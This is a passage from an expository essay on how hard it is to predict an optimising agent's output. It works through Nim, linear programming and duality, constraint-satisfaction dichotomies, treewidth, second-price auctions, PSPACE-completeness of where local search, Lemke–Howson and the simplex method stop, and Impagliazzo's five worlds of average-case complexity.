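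Predicting the minimum spanning tree takes little computation because the agent can find it with little computation. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Song, 2026) presents an algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song that finds the tree in about the time it takes to check it. Aaronson notes that the three researchers credit the main ideas to the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra. The algorithm improves on the previous record only by a factor of α(n), the inverse of the Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any network that a computer could store. But any method has to read all the edge weights, so no observer can be more than a constant factor faster than an agent that uses this algorithm.

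### Nim and its formula

Nim is a two-player game played with several piles of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A game with many large piles has an enormous number of positions, but Charles Bouton found a formula for perfect play in 1901.

The formula uses the exclusive-or of the pile sizes, written ⊕. To calculate it, write the sizes in binary and, in each column, put a 1 if the number of 1s is odd and a 0 if it is even. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

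$011 \oplus 100 \oplus 101 = 010$

The exclusive-or of the pile sizes 3, 4 and 5 is 2. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) states Bouton's theorem: the player to move loses against perfect play if and only if the exclusive-or is 0. The player to move can therefore win here by making it 0, which means changing a pile of size p to p ⊕ 2. This would turn 4 into 6 and 5 into 7, but players can't add counters, so the only winning move is to reduce the pile of 3 to 1.

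The piles are now 1, 4 and 5, with an exclusive-or of 0. Any move by the opponent changes at least one binary digit of one pile, so the exclusive-or is no longer 0. The first player can then make it 0 again by finding the leftmost 1 in the exclusive-or, choosing a pile with a 1 in that column, and changing that pile so that the exclusive-or becomes 0. This turns the pile's 1 in that column into a 0, which makes the pile smaller whatever happens to the digits after it, so the move is always legal. The empty table has an exclusive-or of 0, so the opponent can never be the one to empty it, and the first player eventually takes the last counter.

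A winning position in Nim always has an odd number of winning moves, one for each pile with a 1 in the column where the exclusive-or has its leftmost 1. From a losing position, every move loses against perfect play, so knowing that the player wants to win doesn't help an observer predict the move.

The same method covers many other games. In an impartial game, both players have the same moves available, and under the usual rule the player who cannot move loses. The Sprague–Grundy theorem says that every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim pile, whose size is the position's Grundy number. A position with no moves has Grundy number 0, and any other position has the smallest whole number that isn't the Grundy number of a position one move away. If a game splits into independent parts, a player can calculate each part's number and combine them with exclusive-or. But calculating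 the numbers can take a lot of computation. Zhou and Riis (2022) note in *Impartial Games* that some impartial games are PSPACE-complete, including Node Kayles, in which players take turns removing a point of a network along with its neighbours.

Nobody knows a comparable formula for chess, and Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's exponential-time theorem rules out a fast one for unrestricted chess on boards of every size. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) compared small games by asking a language model to write the weights of a neural network for each one from the rules alone, with no training. Each network had to choose moves without searching, and a table of exceptions supplied the right move where the network's rules failed. Nim needed no exceptions and noughts and crosses needed about 18 per thousand positions,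 but the only exact networks for two chess endgames stored an entry for every position. Compact networks for those endgames found an immediate checkmate in 84.9% and 100% of tests, but succeeded in only 0.57% and 9.13% of full games.

But a long table doesn't prove that no formula exists. Wythoff's game is two-pile Nim in which a player may also take the same number from both piles. Willem Wythoff published a formula for it in 1907, using the golden ratio, yet the network in this experiment needed 890 exceptions per thousand positions. Garrido Merchán therefore treats the tables as upper bounds on the size of network a game requires.

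### Learning Nim from play

A formula that is quick to apply can still be hard to discover. Zhou and Riis trained programs to play Nim using the method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to choose a move. The smallest game started with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The next added a pile of 11, and the largest also added a pile of 13.

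With five piles, the network's first suggestion was right much more often than a random move, but with seven it was hardly better than random. More search didn't fix this. In the opening position with seven piles, taking 7 from the pile of 11 or 11 from the pile of 13 wins. After more than four million simulations, the program had used only about 1% of them on each of these moves.

The paper also reports that the network correctly identified who was winning about 90% of the time with five piles, over 60% with six and close to 50% with seven. The 90% is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because a network that always predicted a win for the player to move would score the same. By Bouton's rule, that player wins from 3,456 of the 3,840 positions in the five-pile game. With seven piles, the same guess would be right about 94% of the time, far more often than the trained network.

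Two control experiments help locate the difficulty. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table for the five-pile game, its first suggestion was right about twice as often, so playing against itself does generate useful training data. In the second experiment, each player owns some of the piles and can take only from those. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis conclude that the obstacle is parity (whether a number of 1s is odd or even), which is hard for networks to learn. But taking one counter at a time is so simple that comparing the two games doesn't separate the effect of parity from that of other kinds of complexity. They also acknowledge that they didn't test a wide range of network designs.

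An observer who knows Bouton's formula for Nim can predict a perfect player's winning move in a few steps, but one who has to learn from examples may do little better than guess.

### Convexity and linear programming

Suppose a company wants to put a depot on a road with shops at 0, 3 and 9 km so that the sum of the squared distances to the shops is as small as possible. The best place is the average, 4 km, where the sum is 16 + 1 + 25 = 42. Moving the depot towards 4 km always reduces this sum, so an agent that makes small improvements until no more are possible will end up there from any starting point.

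This works because the cost is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never goes below the graph. For any options x and y, and any t between 0 and 1,

$f((1-t)x + ty) \le (1-t)f(x) + t f(y)$

If f(y) is less than f(x), the right-hand side is less than f(x) for every t above 0. Making t small gives a better option arbitrarily close to x, so x isn't a local optimum. Every local optimum of a convex problem is therefore a global one, provided the set of allowed options is also convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). If the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ and t is between 0 and 1, there can't be two optima, because the point halfway between them would be better than both.

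Linear programming is a convex problem in which the goal and all the limits are linear. For example, suppose a dairy earns €3,000 per tonne of cheese and €2,000 per tonne of butter. It can make 4 tonnes a day in total and sell at most 3 tonnes of cheese. If it makes x tonnes of cheese and y of butter, it has to

maximise $3x + 2y$ subject to $x + y \le 4$, $\;x \le 3$, $\;x, y \ge 0$

Making 3 tonnes of cheese and 1 of butter earns €11,000. To prove that no plan earns more, double the first limit and add the second:

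$2(x + y) + x \le 2 \cdot 4 + 3$, which simplifies to $3x + 2y \le 11$

A plan can reach 11 only if it meets both limits exactly, which requires x = 3 and y = 1, so the optimum is unique. Other linear programs may have ties.

The multipliers 2 and 1 solve a second linear program, the dual, whose solution gives the lowest upper bound that one can prove by combining the limits. By the duality theorem, this bound equals the original program's optimum if it has one. An observer can therefore check a claimed optimum by checking a list of multipliers, however the agent found it. The multipliers also predict how the agent's score will respond to small changes in the limits. Here, an extra tonne of capacity is worth €2,000, and the best plan with 5 tonnes does earn €13,000.

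Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programming is in P. But the number of arithmetic operations his method needs depends on how many bits the data takes up, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. If the dairy gave its prices to twice as many digits, the method might need more operations, as well as more work for each one. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on how many variables and limits there are. Finding such an algorithm was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list for the 21st century, and it was still open in February 2026, when *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) appeared. OpenAI released one on 24 November. It gives a stronger guarantee about how many operations it takes to find an optimum, but doesn't predict the path that a particular solver, such as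 the simplex method, will take.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, mentions a related new result, an algorithm that finds the best strategies in zero-sum games that combine perfect information with chance. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the game's description, which lists every position. It therefore doesn't make chess on an n-by-n board easy, since the number of positions grows exponentially with n.

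### Constraints of the right type

In 1978 Thomas Schaefer classified problems in which variables take the value 0 or 1 and every constraint comes from a fixed list of types. If all the types belong to the same one of six classes, the problem is in P, and otherwise it is NP-complete. In one class, setting every variable to 0 satisfies every constraint, and in another, setting every variable to 1 does. The other four are 2-SAT, Horn formulas, Horn formulas with 0 and 1 exchanged, and equations that fix whether the number of 1s among some variables is odd or even.

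A 2-SAT clause such as (x or y) is equivalent to two implications: if x is 0 then y is 1, and if y is 0 then x is 1. An observer can solve a 2-SAT formula by following these implications. In the earlier three-variable formula, they lead from y = 0 to a contradiction, which is why y has to be 1. In any 2-SAT formula that has a solution, a variable belongs to the backbone exactly when following the implications from one of its values leads to a contradiction, so the observer can quickly find every variable whose value the goal determines.

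In a Horn formula, each clause has at most one variable without a "not". Such clauses can describe software packages that depend on one another:

- (e): the user wants an editor.
- (not e or f): the editor needs fonts.
- (not e or not f or g): the editor and fonts together need a graphics library.
- (not g or not h): the graphics library conflicts with package h.
- (not k or f): a dictionary, k, also needs the fonts.

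We can start with every variable at 0 and change a variable to 1 only when a clause forces it. The first three clauses give e = 1, f = 1 and g = 1, and the last two already hold, so h and k can stay at 0. Every solution must set these three variables to 1, so this is the only solution with the fewest packages. An installer that adds nothing unnecessary must choose it, but one that only has to satisfy the clauses might also install the dictionary.

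Satisfiability is easy to decide for Horn formulas and for 2-SAT formulas, but it is NP-complete for formulas that mix the two kinds of clause. The 2-SAT clauses (x or x′) and (not x or not x′) make x′ the opposite of x. With an opposite for every variable, (x or y or z) becomes (not x′ or not y′ or not z′), which is a Horn clause. This translation works for any 3-SAT formula.

The reason lies in how solutions combine. If two assignments satisfy a Horn formula, so does the assignment that sets a variable to 1 only where both of them do. In 2-SAT, taking the majority value of each variable across three solutions gives another solution. Neither method works for the mixture. The assignments (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy the clause (x or y), but the Horn method combines them into (0, 0), which does not. Majority fails on (not x or not y or not z), because it combines the solutions (1, 1, 0),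 (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 1).

Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured in the 1990s that the same division into P and NP-complete holds when variables can take any fixed, finite number of values. Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved this in 2017. The problem is in P if solutions can be combined into new ones in a suitable way, and NP-complete otherwise. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P ≠ NP, the division does not extend to all of NP, because some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete.

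An observer who can find a solution may still be unable to find what all solutions have in common. For example, adding "or not t" to every clause of a 3-SAT formula, where t is a new variable, gives a formula that is solved by setting every variable to 0. But t can be 1 exactly when the original formula has a solution, so deciding whether the goal forces t to be 0 is as hard as SAT.

### Constraints in the right arrangement

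Even hard types of constraint can be easy if few of them interact. Suppose a chain can open shops at four sites in a row, with expected profits of 4, 6, 5 and 1, but can't open shops at neighbouring sites. An observer can work along the row, recording the best total so far with the latest site open and with it closed:

| Site | Profit | Best total if open | Best total if closed |
|---|---|---|---|
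| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

To open site 3, for example, the chain must leave site 2 closed, which gives 5 + 4 = 9. The best final total is 9, from opening sites 1 and 3. This method, called dynamic programming, needs two numbers per site, so a thousand sites take a few thousand steps, although there are $2^{1000}$ ways to mark them open or closed. The observer can also tell whether the optimum is unique by recording how many choices reach each total.

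If the sites form a grid, the observer has to record a total for each possible pattern of open and closed sites across its width. A grid 10 sites wide has at most 1,024 patterns per row, but one 50 sites wide can have billions. Treewidth measures this difficulty for any arrangement. It is the smallest k for which one can cover the variables with overlapping groups of at most k + 1, arranged in a tree, such that every constraint fits inside a group and the groups containing any one variable are connected. A row has treewidth 1, and a w-by-w grid has treewidth w. With n variables that can be 0 or 1, dynamic programming takes roughly

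$n \cdot 2^{k+1}$

steps, once the observer has the groups. Finding the best groups is NP-hard in general, but takes linear time for any fixed k.

Some of the evidence that this exponential growth is unavoidable relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Computational Complexity notes was used to derive many hardness results. Those arguments no longer hold, because the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. If P ≠ NP, the running time still can't be polynomial in both n and k, since k is never larger than n.

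### Auctions with a dominant strategy

When agents compete, the best choice for one usually depends on what the others do, and finding an equilibrium can be hard. An agent has a dominant strategy if one option is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the others do. In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy.

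Suppose you value a painting at €100 and are bidding in an auction where the winner pays the highest rival bid. If that bid is €95, a bid of €100 wins and leaves you €5 better off, while a bid of €90 loses. If the highest rival bid is €105, a bid of €110 wins but costs you €5 more than the painting is worth to you. Your bid affects whether you win but not the price you pay, so you can't gain by misstating your value.

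In a second-price auction, an observer who knows that three bidders value a painting at €100, €80 and €60 can predict their bids, the winner and the price of €80 by reading the list once. If the winner paid their own bid instead, the observer would also need to know what each bidder expects the others to do.

The prediction is less certain than for the spanning tree, because other bids sometimes do equally well. For example, if the rival bids are €80 and €60, a bid of €90 gives the same result as a bid of €100. People also make mistakes. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that participants in laboratory second-price auctions tended to bid more than the item was worth to them.

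If the seller offers many items at once and accepts bids on bundles, a generalised version of the pricing rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, still makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, so the observer can still predict every bid. But finding the winners means choosing the non-overlapping bundles with the highest total value, which is NP-hard.

### How one added requirement can make a problem hard

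Each of these problems becomes NP-hard or, for Nim, PSPACE-complete, with the addition given in the last column of the table.

| Structure | Cost of finding the optimum | Is it unique? | Addition that makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | Linear in the number of roads | Yes, if all costs differ | At most two roads per town |
| Nim | Linear in the number of piles and in their digits | An odd number of winning moves, or none | Removing neighbouring points of a network, as in Node Kayles |
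| Linear program | Polynomial number of arithmetic operations | Not always | Whole-number answers |
| 2-SAT | Linear in the length of the formula | Only the backbone is fixed | Horn clauses with three variables |
| Horn formula | Linear in the length of the formula | Yes, for the solution with the fewest 1s | Clauses such as (x or y) |
| Treewidth k | About $n \cdot 2^{k+1}$ steps | Not always, but the method can check | An overall budget, if amounts can have many digits |
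| Second-price auction | One pass through the values | Yes, as a dominant strategy | Bids on bundles |

For linear programs, one can see the change by writing a SAT clause as a limit. The clause (x or y or not z) becomes

$x + y + (1 - z) \ge 1$

with each variable between 0 and 1. If fractions are allowed, setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies every three-variable clause, since the left-hand side is then 1.5. If the variables have to be whole numbers, solving the limits means solving the formula.

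In the four-town example, the cheapest network had three roads meeting at A. If the council now limits each town to two roads, the network must be a single route through all the towns, and the cheapest is C–B–A–D, at 8 million. This route leaves out A–C, the second-cheapest road, so an agent that accepts the cheapest useful road at each step can now make a mistake. With many towns, this is a version of the travelling salesman problem.

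Even without the road costs, finding a spanning tree whose busiest town has as few roads as possible is NP-hard. But Bhattacharya, Farokhnejad and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Degree Spanning Tree*, note that in the early 1990s Martin Fürer and Balaji Raghavachari found a polynomial-time algorithm for building a tree in which no town has more than one road above that minimum. An observer can therefore narrow the minimum to two consecutive numbers in polynomial time, although deciding between them is NP-hard.

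## Predicting where one particular algorithm stops

When all the road costs differ, every correct planner builds the same cheapest network, so an observer can predict it from the goal. But many goals can be met by more than one answer. In the three-variable formula, for example, the value of x depends on which value the solver tries first. For several well-known algorithms, predicting which answer they return seems to be much harder than finding an answer that meets the goal.

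Some algorithms don't always reach the goal, which gives the observer more possible results to consider. Local search starts from a candidate and keeps moving to a better one nearby, until no neighbour is better. Suppose a solver changes one variable of the formula at a time, and only when this makes more clauses true:

| Starting values of x, y, z | Final values | True clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0,0,1 or 0,1,0 | 0,1,1 | 3 |
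| 1,0,1 or 1,1,0 | 1,1,1 | 3 |
| 0,0,0 | 0,0,0 | 2 |
| 1,0,0 | 1,0,0 | 2 |

The last two starts don't solve the formula, but no single change improves them, so they are local optima. The solver never changes x, so in this example an observer who knows the start can immediately predict the result. On larger problems, a local search can pass through exponentially many candidates before it stops.

Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988) introduced the complexity class PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem in PLS comes with three fast programs. The first produces a starting candidate, the second scores any candidate, and the third finds a better neighbour or reports that there is none. Running the third program once is enough to check whether a candidate is a local optimum, but not whether the algorithm would stop there, since its path might lead to a different one.

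### The other end of the line

PPAD, the class used earlier for Nash equilibria, has the same gap, because its standard problem accepts an end of any path. Suppose the program that describes the paths uses three-digit binary numbers for the points and gives these two lines:

- 000 → 101 → 010 → 111
- 001 → 100

An observer who starts at 000 and needs any other end can answer 111, 001 or 100, and the program will confirm each one. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2018) bases its proofs on a different problem, finding the other end of the line that starts at 000, for which only 111 is correct. The program confirms that 111 is an end, but not that it is on the line from 000, and nobody knows a short proof of this in general.

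Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that finding the other end of a given line is PSPACE-complete. The reason is that a line can record the run of any program with limited memory:

1. A program with n bits of memory is always in one of $2^n$ states. Each state becomes a point.
2. An arrow leads from each state to the state one step later, which a small circuit can compute.
3. No point may have two incoming arrows, but ordinary programs often reach one state from two others. For example, setting a bit to 0 erases what it was before. Charles Bennett showed in 1989 how to rewrite any program so that every step can be undone, with only polynomially more memory.
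4. The line starts at the program's first state and ends at its last, which contains the answer.

Anyone who could quickly find the other end of any line could therefore quickly solve any problem solvable with polynomial memory, including deciding who wins the spoiler's game on a formula. The end of a different line would not help, because the program never visits it. Following a line takes little memory, since only the current point must be stored, but a line through 100-bit states can have up to $10^{30}$ points.

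Researchers have found similar gaps for several practical algorithms:

| Algorithm | Finding any acceptable result | Finding the result the algorithm reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Local search for Max-Cut | PLS-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| k-means, moving one item at a time | PLS-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Lemke–Howson method for two-player games | PPAD-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Simplex method with Dantzig's rule | In P | PSPACE-complete in general, in P if the optimum is unique |

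The hardness in the last column depends on P ≠ PSPACE. This is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE, and P ≠ PSPACE might hold even if P = NP.

### Local search and clustering

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, credit Johnson and colleagues with showing that computing the final outcome of local search is PSPACE-complete. Later work extended this result to many specific problems, including Max-Cut, where a simple local search starts with points divided into two groups and moves one point at a time to the other group if this increases the total weight of the links between the groups. Manthey, Morawietz and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Local Search for Euclidean Clustering Problem*, note that such results can be transferred from one problem to another with "tight" reductions, which preserve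 the lengths of the paths as well as the answers. The result then holds whatever rule the algorithm uses to choose among improving moves. For every problem they study, they can also construct instances and starting points from which even the shortest series of improving moves is exponentially long.

The k-means method divides data into k clusters. Suppose four customers live at the corners of a rectangle 3 km wide and 2 km high, and a company wants two depots. The method assigns each customer to the nearest depot, moves each depot to the average position of its customers, and repeats. If the depots start on the left and right, each ends up serving the two customers on its side, and the squared distances from customers to depots add up to 4. If they start at the top and bottom, the method stops with a total of 9. The first result is better because its total is lower, but an observer who doesn't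 know the starting positions can't tell which one the method will return.

*The Complexity of the k-means Method* (Roughgarden and Wang, 2016) proves that one can choose data for which running the method solves a PSPACE-complete problem. Manthey and colleagues proved the results in the table for a simpler version, which moves one item to another cluster whenever this lowers the total. Those results hold even with two clusters.

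### Equilibria that a procedure selects

In the earlier stag-and-hare game, the hunters could end up choosing either animal, because both outcomes are equilibria. In the 1970s and 1980s, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a theory to select one equilibrium in such cases. In their tracing procedure, each player starts with a guess about what the other will do, and the procedure gradually replaces that guess with what the other player actually does.

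Suppose each hunter first thinks the other has a 50% chance of choosing the stag. The stag is then worth 4 on average and the hare 1, so both choose the stag. As t rises from 0 to 1, the procedure follows an equilibrium of the mixed game

$G_t = (1-t)\,G_0 + t\,G$

where $G_0$ is the game against the guess and G is the real game. Choosing the stag stays best throughout, so the procedure predicts that both will hunt it. If the first guess had been below 1/8, it would have predicted two hares.

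In larger games, t doesn't always increase steadily from 0 to 1 along the path. Goldberg and colleagues built examples of this kind of path-following in which t changes direction exponentially many times. They proved that finding the equilibrium the tracing procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects a unique equilibrium in almost all games, but in the worst case that equilibrium is harder to compute than an arbitrary one.

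The Lemke–Howson method, from the 1960s, also follows a path to an equilibrium. Its user first picks one of the players' strategies, and different picks can lead to different equilibria. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding even one of the equilibria the method could return is PSPACE-complete. They put two copies of a hard game inside a larger one, so that whichever strategy the user picks, at least one copy doesn't contain it. That copy then encodes the other end of the line.

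### Gradient descent

Gradient descent, the method behind most neural network training, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers a function fastest. In online gradient descent, the function changes with each training example. Chatziafratis and colleagues showed that feeding the algorithm a fixed list of examples repeatedly in the same order can make the weights carry out any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory. In their construction, a weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a bit not yet computed.

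The main case is the support vector machine, a simple classifier that changes its weights only when it gets an example wrong or nearly wrong. This rule works like an "if" statement. In a simplified version with one weight w, an example with value v adds v to w if wv < 1, and otherwise does little or nothing. An example with v = −2 turns +1 into −1, but leaves −1 alone. A second example with v = +1 then turns −1 into 0, so the two examples together erase a bit stored as +1 or −1. Similar groups of examples can copy and combine bits, which is enough to build any circuit.

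As a result, it is PSPACE-hard to say whether the first weight will ever be positive. But the function is convex, and over time the weights get close to a single best point, which an observer can compute from the data. As the paper puts it, "Viewed from afar, OGD is nearly converging". An observer who knows the goal can therefore predict roughly where the weights will be, while the hard question concerns small movements around that point. Chatziafratis and colleagues also extend the result to neural networks with one hidden layer. In each case, someone has to choose the examples and their order to suit the computation.

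For functions that aren't convex, finding even one place where gradient descent could stop can be hard. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) shows this for functions given by a circuit over a bounded region. Finding any stopping point of such a function is complete for PPAD∩PLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS, even if the function has only two variables. If every problem in this class could be solved quickly, then an algorithm given one PPAD-complete instance and one PLS-complete instance could quickly solve at least one of them, which theorists doubt is possible.

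This hardness appears only at very high precision. Suppose the function's values lie between 0 and 1, and gradient descent stops when a step would improve the value by no more than ε. Every earlier step improved it by more than ε, so the algorithm takes at most 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.001, an observer can run the algorithm to the end in at most 1,000 steps. With ε = $10^{-50}$, this could take $10^{50}$ steps, although ε has only 50 digits.

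### The simplex method

The simplex method solves linear programs by moving between corners of the region of allowed plans, improving the score at each step. In the earlier dairy example, it can start with no production. George Dantzig's original rule first increases the product that earns more per tonne, which is cheese. The method moves to 3 tonnes of cheese, then to 3 tonnes of cheese and 1 of butter, and stops. A rule that increases butter first passes through the plan with 4 tonnes of butter and ends at the same plan as Dantzig's rule, because the optimum is unique.

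If butter also earned €3,000, the best total would be €12,000, and the method could reach it in two ways. Starting with cheese leads to 3 tonnes of cheese and 1 of butter, while starting with butter leads to 4 tonnes of butter. An observer can still quickly find which variables are the same in all the best plans. For cheese, they require the total to be €12,000, then solve one linear program for the least cheese in any such plan and another for the most. The answers are 0 and 3 tonnes, so the goal does not determine the amount of cheese. Repeating this for every variable is equivalent to finding a formula's backbone, which is hard for SAT but takes polynomial time here.

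In *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2014), Fearnley and Savani proved that predicting which optimal solution the simplex method reaches under Dantzig's rule is PSPACE-complete, however the rule breaks ties between steps. Their linear program contains an $n$-bit binary clock and two copies of a circuit. At each tick, one circuit computes a result while the other stores the previous result as its own input, and then they swap roles. The simplex method moves the clock through all $2^n$ settings, so the solution it reaches contains the result of running the circuit that many times.

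When the optimum is unique, the final plan is easy to predict, but the route to it may be hard to predict without replaying a very long run. Fearnley and Savani also proved that it is PSPACE-complete to tell whether Dantzig's rule will ever select a particular variable along the way, and this result doesn't depend on ties between final plans.

### When the goal beats replay

For a linear program with one best plan, the observer can ignore the simplex method and compute the plan with any polynomial-time algorithm. This may take much less computation than replay. Victor Klee and George Minty published the classic example in 1972. In one version, the task is to maximise $x_1$ subject to

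$0 \le x_d \le 1$ and $\varepsilon x_{i+1} \le x_i \le 1 - \varepsilon x_{i+1}$ for each i < d

where ε is a small positive number. With two variables and ε = 0.1, the corners are (0, 0), (0.1, 1), (0.9, 1) and (1, 0). A walk that always takes the smallest improvement visits all four. With 50 variables it visits all $2^{50}$ corners, which takes about 36 years at a million steps a second.

An observer can find the optimum from the limits alone. The variable $x_1$ can't be more than 1, and it can equal 1 only if $x_2 = 0$. The lower limits then force $x_3$ and every later variable to be 0, so the walk must end at (1, 0, …, 0).

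The rule causes the slow walk, since a single edge leads directly from the start to the optimum. *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules* (Disser, Loho and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar weakness for a large family of rules. Any rule that has no memory or randomness, and compares the available moves only by a fixed order, rate of improvement and total improvement, takes at least about $2^{\sqrt{N}}$ steps on some inputs of size N. That left open whether a better rule could always find a short walk.

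The polynomial Hirsch conjecture said that a short walk always exists. In the 1950s, Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d steps are always enough to get from any corner to any other, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of limits. In the dairy example, n − d is 2, and no two corners are more than 2 steps apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but Huiberts notes that its distances exceeded n − d by only about 5%. Researchers then focused on whether some polynomial in n and d would always be enough. OpenAI's disproof of 24 November 2026 shows that no polynomial is. Kalai, who ran a collaborative project on the conjecture in 2010, notes that the counterexamples have just twice as many limits as dimensions.

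Every corner is the only optimum for some linear goal. So there are linear programs on which a simplex method that walks along the edges takes more than polynomial time under any pivot rule, while an observer can compute its final plan in polynomial time. This doesn't contradict Kosoy, because the observer uses a faster algorithm than the agent.

Huiberts thinks the disproof has little practical relevance, and reports that the smallest counterexample has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. Real simplex programs also don't keep strictly to the corners. For instance, they slightly alter the limits, and Huiberts and colleagues have proved that simplex methods that do this run in polynomial time. The disproof also doesn't cover methods that pass through points outside the allowed region. In *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (2014), Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein point out that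 short routes through such points always exist.

### Why most runs are easier to predict

Anyone who has the program can find where a short run stops by replaying it. So unless P = PSPACE, the PSPACE-completeness results depend on runs that take more than polynomial time.

Such long runs seem to be rare outside constructed examples. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that, whatever the original input, one version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to that input. David Arthur, Bodo Manthey and Heiko Röglin proved a similar result for k-means. On such inputs, an observer who has the program and the starting point can usually predict the result by running the program from that point. These findings don't help an observer who knows only the goal, since even a short run can end at any of several local optima.

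A long run can also be easy to predict. The shadow vertex rule, another version of the simplex method, starts with an artificial goal for which the first corner is best, and gradually changes it into the real one. In the dairy example with the original prices, the artificial goal could be to lose €1,000 on each tonne of either product. When the goal has moved a fraction λ of the way, the earnings in thousands of euros per tonne are

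cheese: −1 + 4λ, butter: −1 + 3λ

Producing nothing is best until λ = 1/4, making only cheese is best until λ = 1/3, and after that the best plan is 3 tonnes of cheese and 1 of butter. An observer can tell whether the method will visit the plan with 4 tonnes of butter just by checking whether that plan is best for some λ. Butter would have to earn at least as much as cheese, which requires λ ≤ 0, and make no loss, which requires λ ≥ 1/3. No λ meets both conditions, so the method never visits that plan. Adler and colleagues show that this check takes polynomial time for any corner of any linear program, even though the method's path can be exponentially long.

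## How hard the problems are that predictors actually meet

Hard instances of other problems may be as rare in practice as long simplex runs. A predictor's data contains formulas that engineers needed to solve and chess positions that players reached. These may be much easier than the worst cases of the same size, and worst-case results can change without affecting them. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms like those that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis give no speedup on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

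*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weaker form of worst-case hardness, the Satisfiability Hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, remains plausible. It proves the hypothesis equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant ε > 0. But an observer can't learn from either result how hard it will be to predict what a solver will do on next week's timetable.

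### Easy on average

Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity in 1986. It pairs each problem with a probability distribution over its instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, explain why defining "easy on average" as a polynomial average running time fails. Suppose an algorithm takes $n^2$ steps on every n-bit input except one, where it takes $2^n$. If all inputs are equally likely, the average is about $n^2 + 1$. On a computer that squares every running time, that one input raises the average above $2^n$.

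Levin's definition, in an equivalent form, allows long running times if they are rare enough. An algorithm is polynomial on average if there are a polynomial p and a constant c > 0 such that

$\Pr[\text{running time} > T] \le p(n)/T^c$

For example, with p(n) = n and c = 1/2, at most 1% of 100-bit inputs can take more than $10^8$ steps, and at most 0.1% can take more than $10^{10}$. Someone drawing inputs at random would therefore need at least 1,000 draws on average to find one that takes more than $10^{10}$ steps.

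The theory has to restrict the distributions, because some make the average case as hard as the worst case. Suppose the probability of each formula depends on the length of the shortest program that prints it, and halves with each extra bit. A short program can go through all formulas of size n and print the one on which a given solver is slowest. That formula therefore has a fairly high probability, so a solver that is fast on average must be fast on it too. But the program would take an enormous time to run. Theorists usually consider only samplable distributions, which some polynomial-time random process can produce. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention an argument that every distribution found in nature is samplable.

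### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, described five worlds consistent with what theorists could prove. They differ partly in whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs.

| World | What is true there | What an observer who knows the goal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly | Solve any NP search problem in polynomial time |
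| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Solve most instances from any samplable source |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Fail on many instances, but learn to predict efficient agents from their past outputs |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Fail even on some problems whose author knows the answer |
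| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Fail even on some problems that strangers agreed on in public and can both solve |

Impagliazzo points out that the time needed to solve a problem in Heuristica may depend on how long someone took to think it up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes time T to think up, it takes 2T to solve. The second problem builds on that solution, so it has taken 3T to think up and takes 6T to solve. The tenth takes 39,366T to solve. So although Heuristica seems good for observers, they could meet infeasible problems there when forecasting a long research programme or a design process that keeps building on its own results.

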